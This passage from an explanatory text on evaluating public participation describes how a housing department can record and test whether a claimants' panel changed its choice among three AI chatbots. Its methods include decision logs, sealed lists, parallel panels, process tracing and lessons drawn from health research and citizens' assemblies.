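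The evidence that B is better than C is much weaker. They differ by five points, with an interval from about 4 points in C's favour to 14 in B's, and B would have failed the test with only two more wrong answers. The panel can still apply the pass mark it agreed in advance, but these results don't prove that C is worse. All these intervals are calculated as if the members' cases were a random sample. They are not, so 9% cannot be taken as the rate at which B will fail claimants in general.

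The scores also don't show that the claimants' knowledge made the difference. If the officials had supplied another 100 cases, A might have failed just as many.

### Keeping a decision log

The simplest way to track the claimants' input is to keep a decision log, which is a dated record of each suggestion, the response to it and what changed. Part of the housing log might look like this.

| Date | Suggestion | Response | What changed |
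|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Test for wrong deadlines | Already on the officials' list of 12 February | Nothing |
| 4 March | Fail answers that treat the claimant as a suspect | Accepted | A new criterion, which A fails in six cases |
| 11 March | Test spoken questions | Refused, because none of the three products accepts them | Nothing in this test. The panel asked for speech in the next tender |
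| 18 March | Limit answers to 80 words | Accepted with a limit of 150 words | A new criterion, but no product's result |

The log has to include refusals, since a list of accepted suggestions cannot show how often the department said no. The person who made a suggestion should confirm its entry, and the panel should keep its own copy of the log.

Records like this are rare. Hughes and Duffy searched for participatory research and found 86 results, but only ten gave specific details of how people had taken part and what difference it had made. In the British council evaluations that Wort and colleagues studied, researchers, officials and members of the public all said that involvement had done good. Wort and colleagues concluded that people would know more about its effects if teams recorded them more formally and reported back.

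A log is weak evidence of cause, however. It shows that a claimant suggested a criterion on 4 March and that the department then adopted it, but the department might have included the criterion even if she had said nothing.

### What health researchers have recorded

Without a log, researchers have to rely on memory. *Understanding the Influence and Impact of Stakeholder Engagement in Patient-centered Outcomes Research* (Maurer, Mangrum and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with people from 58 projects funded by the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American funder that requires its projects to engage patients and others with an interest in the results. The interviewees were 58 researchers, some joined by a colleague, and 51 partners, who included patients, carers, advocates and clinicians. They gave 387 examples of influence, which Maurer and colleagues sorted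 into five types.

| Type of influence | What partners did | Interviews that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting | Changed the study's direction or proposed new plans | 74% |
| Co-producing | Worked jointly with researchers or led a task | 69% |
| Refining | Improved existing plans or materials | 65% |
| Limited or none | Made suggestions that researchers could not or did not use, or had little to suggest | 33% |
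| Confirming | Endorsed existing plans | 11% |

In one project, people did not want their blood samples to leave the community, so the researchers arranged for local health services to do the laboratory work. In another, the researchers had planned to recruit patients in person until a clinic told them that many were farmers who lived two or three hours away.

Of the 387 examples, 306 (79%) had at least one reported effect on the study. These examples show what influence can look like, but the percentage doesn't measure how often a typical project achieves it. The interviewees chose the examples, so any suggestion that everybody had forgotten is missing. Maurer and colleagues also prioritized projects whose leaders had already reported influence or had engaged several kinds of people at several stages.

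The partners and researchers interviewed also remembered different things, although they were describing largely the same projects. Redirecting came up in 82% of the interviews with partners and 67% of those with researchers, while refining came up in 47% and 81%. Partners may overstate their influence, or researchers may remember a change of direction as a small improvement. A log written at the time could help show which explanation is right.

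The effects were changes in how researchers planned and ran their studies, such as making recruitment easier or choosing outcomes that patients cared about. In the housing test, the equivalent would mostly be changes to criteria and test cases. About two-thirds of the projects were still running, so it was too early to tell whether patients were healthier.

Researchers who want to report such effects can use a checklist called GRIPP2. Staniszewska, Brett and colleagues (2017), in *GRIPP2 reporting checklists*, developed it through three rounds of a Delphi survey, which 143 people joined and 112 completed, followed by a meeting. The long version has 34 items and is for studies mainly about involvement. It asks how the researchers captured the effects of involvement and how rigorous their method was. The short version has five items, for studies in which involvement is a side issue:

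1. the aim of the involvement
2. the methods
3. the results, both positive and negative
4. how far involvement influenced the study overall
5. what went well and what did not.

An AI evaluation could adopt the short version of the checklist almost unchanged. Its requirement to report negative results is particularly useful, since research teams seldom volunteer them. But researchers fill in the checklist themselves, and nobody has to verify the answers. When Staniszewska and colleagues applied it to their own project, they judged that their patient partners' involvement had been "very effective". They gave concrete reasons, such as the partners' help in recruiting survey participants, but they did not compare the result with what they would have produced alone.

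Scholz and Bevan (2021), in *Toward more mindful reporting of patient and public involvement in healthcare*, raise the more basic objection that checklists do nothing about tokenism or unequal power. They also found it divisive to complete GRIPP2 for a paper on which a service user was a full author, because no other author's contribution needed a checklist. That complaint is fair when a paper's authors share control. The housing department does not share control with the claimants in that way, so it should have to account for how it used their work.

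### Sealed lists and parallel panels

After claimants point out a harm, officials may sincerely believe they would have thought of it anyway. To prevent this, the department's officials write down the harms they would test, the cases they would use, the pass marks and the product they currently prefer. They do this before the department recruits anyone, then date and seal the list and give it to the independent tester, who opens it after the panel has finished.

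Two people then compare the sealed list with the final one, without knowing which is which. Suppose the final list has 20 criteria, of which 13 match the sealed list, four are sealed criteria whose meaning has changed, and three are new. The tester can also run the sealed test on all three chatbots to see which one would have won. This is much harder for a climate policy, because a government can't go back and try its old plan under the same conditions.

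Officials who know about the comparison may write a longer list than usual, which makes the claimants' contribution look smaller, though claimants still benefit from the better list. A more serious weakness is that officials might have improved their list during those weeks anyway, perhaps after reading about a failure in another city.

A parallel panel can help show whether the claimants or the extra time led to a change. The department randomly assigns its officials to two groups. Both start from the same list and have the same number of days, but only one works with claimants. The Quebec trial and the two American panels on brain scans used this kind of comparison. If both groups add a criterion about frightening answers, the extra time probably explains it. If only the group with claimants adds one, the claimants probably made the difference. Using several pairs of groups would make that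 conclusion more reliable.

A full parallel panel is too expensive for most cities. The department could instead ask officials who have not met the claimants to write another 100 cases. If A fails 8 of those and 22 of the claimants' cases, extra effort alone does not explain why A lost. The officials' cases should be used only for comparison and not for deciding the purchase.

### Why a match does not prove influence

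Many studies of citizens' assemblies have no sealed list or parallel panel. Researchers instead count how many recommendations match later policy. A study of assemblies in Gdansk, Poland, shows why this can mislead.

Gdansk held Poland's first citizens' assemblies in 2016 and 2017, and the city's president said their recommendations would be binding. According to *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens’ Assemblies*, the city implemented about 75% of them. Most of the rest were too general to tell whether the city had followed them. On these figures, Gdansk looks at least as successful as the French convention.

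But the city carried out at least 11% of the recommendations for other reasons, such as a national law, pressure from interested groups or another participation exercise. It had planned some measures, and even put some into effect, before the assemblies met. One interviewee said that the city had used the assembly "in a little bit manipulative way" to win public acceptance for ideas it already had. Neither the authorities nor interested groups monitored whether the city carried out the recommendations.

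Subtracting the 11% leaves at most about 64% that the assemblies could have caused. The true share may be lower, because the 11% covers only the recommendations for which the research found another cause. The assemblies produced some new solutions that the city adopted and sped up a few decisions that officials expected to make later. In a simple count of matches, those earlier decisions look the same as new policy. *Policy impact of local democratic innovations*, a paper on three Gdansk assemblies, describes their effect as positive but not very strong.

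In Brussels in 2017, 40 residents spent four days discussing transport and produced 74 ideas for a ten-year plan. Vrydagh (2022), in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, found that 48 of the ideas (65%) matched the first version of the plan at least partly, and 32 (43%) matched it fully. To account for decision-makers' earlier plans, he then checked the ideas against the regional government's coalition agreement and the transport minister's party programme, both from 2014.

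| Ideas from the residents | Number | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the earlier documents | 31 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| Added something to an existing aim | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| New | 30 | 7 | 6 | 17 |

The plan fully adopted 7 of the 30 new ideas, compared with 25 of the 44 that fitted existing aims. Some of those seven may not have been new to the policymakers. When Vrydagh interviewed people closely involved in the plan, the policymakers could not recall learning any new idea from the residents. One said, "content-wise I have discovered nothing." They had not published their own plans, so an idea they had known about for years could look new to Vrydagh. A sealed list of the policymakers' ideas, made before the residents gave theirs, would have shown which ideas were new.

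The interviews also revealed an effect that the documents did not. The plan aimed to reduce car use, and the policymakers behind it faced hostile media coverage. The residents' support gave them the confidence to continue and helped them persuade politicians that the public was on their side. This support may have affected the decision more than any of the seven new ideas did, though the policymakers had an obvious reason to stress public support for their own plan.

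A mismatch between a recommendation and the resulting policy can be misleading too. The residents wanted a toll for drivers from outside Brussels. The policymakers said European law did not allow them to exempt residents, so they planned a charge per kilometre for everyone. Vrydagh counted this as partial adoption, but warned that such legal reasons can be a pretext.

### Tracing a decision that happens only once

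The city will choose a chatbot once, so it cannot compare its decision with that of an identical city that had no panel. It can instead use process tracing, which means collecting evidence about how a decision came about and testing it against other explanations. Pfeffer and his colleagues developed a version for citizens' assemblies, which has four steps when applied to the housing purchase.

1. Find out what the department planned before the panel met. If it already intended to buy B, the panel probably did not change the choice.
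2. Find out whether the plan changed in the direction that the panel wanted.
3. Work out what the department would have bought without the panel, by asking the people who made the decision and checking other causes. The supplier of A may have raised its price, for example.
4. Compare this estimate with what the department did. The difference is the panel's effect.

Most of the work is in the third step, where some evidence is much more informative than the rest. Praise from the head of housing is worth little, because the head would probably praise the panel whether or not it had changed anything. The general rule is that a piece of evidence should change one's mind only as far as it is more likely under one explanation than under the other:

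odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the panel changed the decision ÷ chance of this evidence if it did not)

Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that the panel changed the decision. If public praise is 95% likely when the panel changed the decision and 90% likely when it did not, finding praise raises the odds only to 1.06 to 1. Suppose the investigator instead finds an email, written the day before the panel's results arrived, in which the purchasing team recommends A. If such an email is 60% likely when the panel changed the decision and 5% likely when it did not, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. These percentages are judgements, so the investigator should publish them for others to dispute.

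Researchers who use process tracing sort evidence into four types according to this logic.

| Type | Housing example | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The head of housing praises the panel | It hardly helps either way |
| Hoop | The department had not planned to buy B, and then did | Influence is possible. Without this evidence, it is very unlikely |
| Smoking gun | Several credible officials separately say that the panel changed their choice | Influence is very likely. Without this evidence, it is still possible |
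| Doubly decisive | A credible official who knows how the decision came about confirms it | Influence is likely. If a thorough search finds no such official, it is unlikely |

Pfeffer and his colleagues treat one valid statement from a credible expert as doubly decisive, although they acknowledge that officials can have an incentive to give biased answers. This standard seems too generous for the housing panel, because the officials who know most about the purchase would also like to say that they listened. An email or draft from before the decision is safer evidence.

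The first two steps can also miss real influence. Berlin's climate assembly supported an existing plan to stop extending a motorway. Someone comparing documents would find nothing new and no change, even if the government would have dropped the plan without that support. To catch such cases, the researchers began each interview by asking whether the expert knew of any proposal that had made a difference. *Assessing the influence of participation on decision making* reports that only a small share of the Berlin proposals influenced policy, and that many overlapped with what the authorities already did or planned.

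### The case against measuring impact

Russell, Fudge and Greenhalgh (2020) argue in *The impact of public involvement in health research* that this search for effects does harm, because people come to do whatever they can count. England's National Institute for Health Research, for example, reported how many workshops it held and how many involvement staff it employed, but these figures do not show whether patients changed a study. Harm to participants and the balance of power are harder to count, so researchers rarely report them. Russell and colleagues accept that the effects of involvement are worth exploring, but they object to treating involvement like a drug with a fixed dose and effect.

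In *Measuring the impact of participatory research in psychiatry*, Friesen, Lignou and colleagues (2019) call the scientific argument for involving patients epistemic and the fairness argument ethical. The ethical argument is especially strong in psychiatry because of its history of coercion and abuse. Friesen and colleagues write that patients fought for a voice in research "because they have a right to be there".

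On this view, a focus on impact can make doubts about involvement self-fulfilling. If a study finds that patients did not improve the research, sceptical researchers will make less effort to involve them. The patients then have even less chance to contribute, which seems to prove the sceptics right. Good figures can also mislead. Friesen and colleagues describe an autism research consortium that followed the guidelines on involvement exactly, but included only people who accepted its basic premises, such as that autism is an illness to treat. A count of suggestions adopted could have made it look as if the consortium gave the community a great deal of influence.

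These are strong arguments against using impact to decide whether people may take part. A voter whose candidate loses has not changed the result, but that is no reason to take away her vote. The right to vote also includes the right to have the vote counted, so somebody has to check the count. If the mandate requires claimants to approve the list of harms and the department quietly drops a harm from it, the department has broken its promise even if the test is no less accurate, and claimants need a record to prove it. The ethical argument therefore also requires evidence of what happened to people's input.

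Many people who work on involvement seem to hold both views. *Exploring perceived barriers, drivers, impacts and the need for evaluation* (Snape, Kirkham and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey in which 231 researchers, managers, funders and members of the public completed two rounds. They saw involvement as valuable in itself but also clearly supported evaluating its impact. Only 43% of those invited answered the first round, so the result may not represent the whole field. Snape and colleagues add that evaluation can help limit harm to the people involved, which is a better reason to evaluate than the survey result.

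The objections do affect what the department should record. Friesen and colleagues propose examining how people share power in a project, including whether it began with a community's needs and how early participants joined. The housing log could record who put each item on the agenda and how often claimants got their way when officials disagreed with them. Someone outside the department should also ask members what burdens taking part placed on them. None of these measures should become a target, because if the department has to show that it accepted 80% of suggestions, its staff will steer members towards easy ones.

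### When nothing should change

Sometimes the input rightly changes nothing. If the panel names 18 harms and the sealed list already contains all of them, with good test cases for each, the officials did their job. The department should publish that result without inventing a small change to please the panel. Input can also be useful without changing the plan. In one of the PCORI projects, researchers who doubted that a complicated study was feasible went ahead after their partners encouraged them.

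The department still has to show that the list covered the claimants' concerns. For example, the tester can check whether "politeness" covers answers that treat claimants as suspects by scoring the same answers for politeness and for whether they treat claimants as suspects. If claimants object to 15 answers and only four of them fail on politeness, the officials' list did not cover the harm.

Agreement is also less reassuring if the department picked members who were likely to agree, or if the members saw the officials' list before writing their own. If officials learned from an earlier panel, their sealed list will already contain claimants' ideas, and comparing the two lists will wrongly suggest that claimants had nothing to add. The log should therefore record where each item on the officials' list came from.

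The members' pay comes to £24,000, so the city may ask whether it needs a panel next time. That officials missed nothing in one purchase is little evidence that they will miss nothing in the next. If they miss nothing in several purchases, the city could reasonably spend less on searching for harms, but it would still need claimants' approval for the pass marks.

### A check for outsiders

Health researchers already have checklists that outsiders can use to appraise patient and public involvement in a published study. *Frameworks for supporting patient and public involvement in research*, a systematic review, found four, two of them from the GRIPP team. The following check serves the same purpose for published AI evaluations that claim community influence.

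| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| 1. What could participants decide? | A mandate dated before recruitment began |
| 2. Who took part, and who chose them? | Numbers, method of recruitment, refusals and people who left |
| 3. What had the evaluators planned already? | A dated list of criteria, cases and pass marks from before they met participants |
| 4. What happened to each suggestion? | A log that includes refusals and reasons |
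| 5. Which parts of the test came from participants? | Labels on the criteria and test cases |
| 6. Could a good average hide a failure on participants' cases? | Separate scores and pass marks for those cases |
| 7. Does the result change without their input? | Scores and rankings both ways, with the uncertainty |
| 8. What would the commissioner have decided otherwise? | Documents from before the decision, and other possible causes |
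| 9. Do participants agree with the published account? | A statement that the commissioner could not edit |
| 10. What happened to people afterwards? | Later records of harm to those affected, and of any harm to participants |

The answers limit what the evaluators can claim. If questions 3 and 4 have no answer, they can say that people took part, but not that those people changed the test. They need an answer to question 7 to claim that the input changed the ranking, and an answer to question 8 to claim that it changed the decision. They can claim that it made anyone safer only if they can answer question 10 and compare the chosen system with the one the commissioner would otherwise have used.
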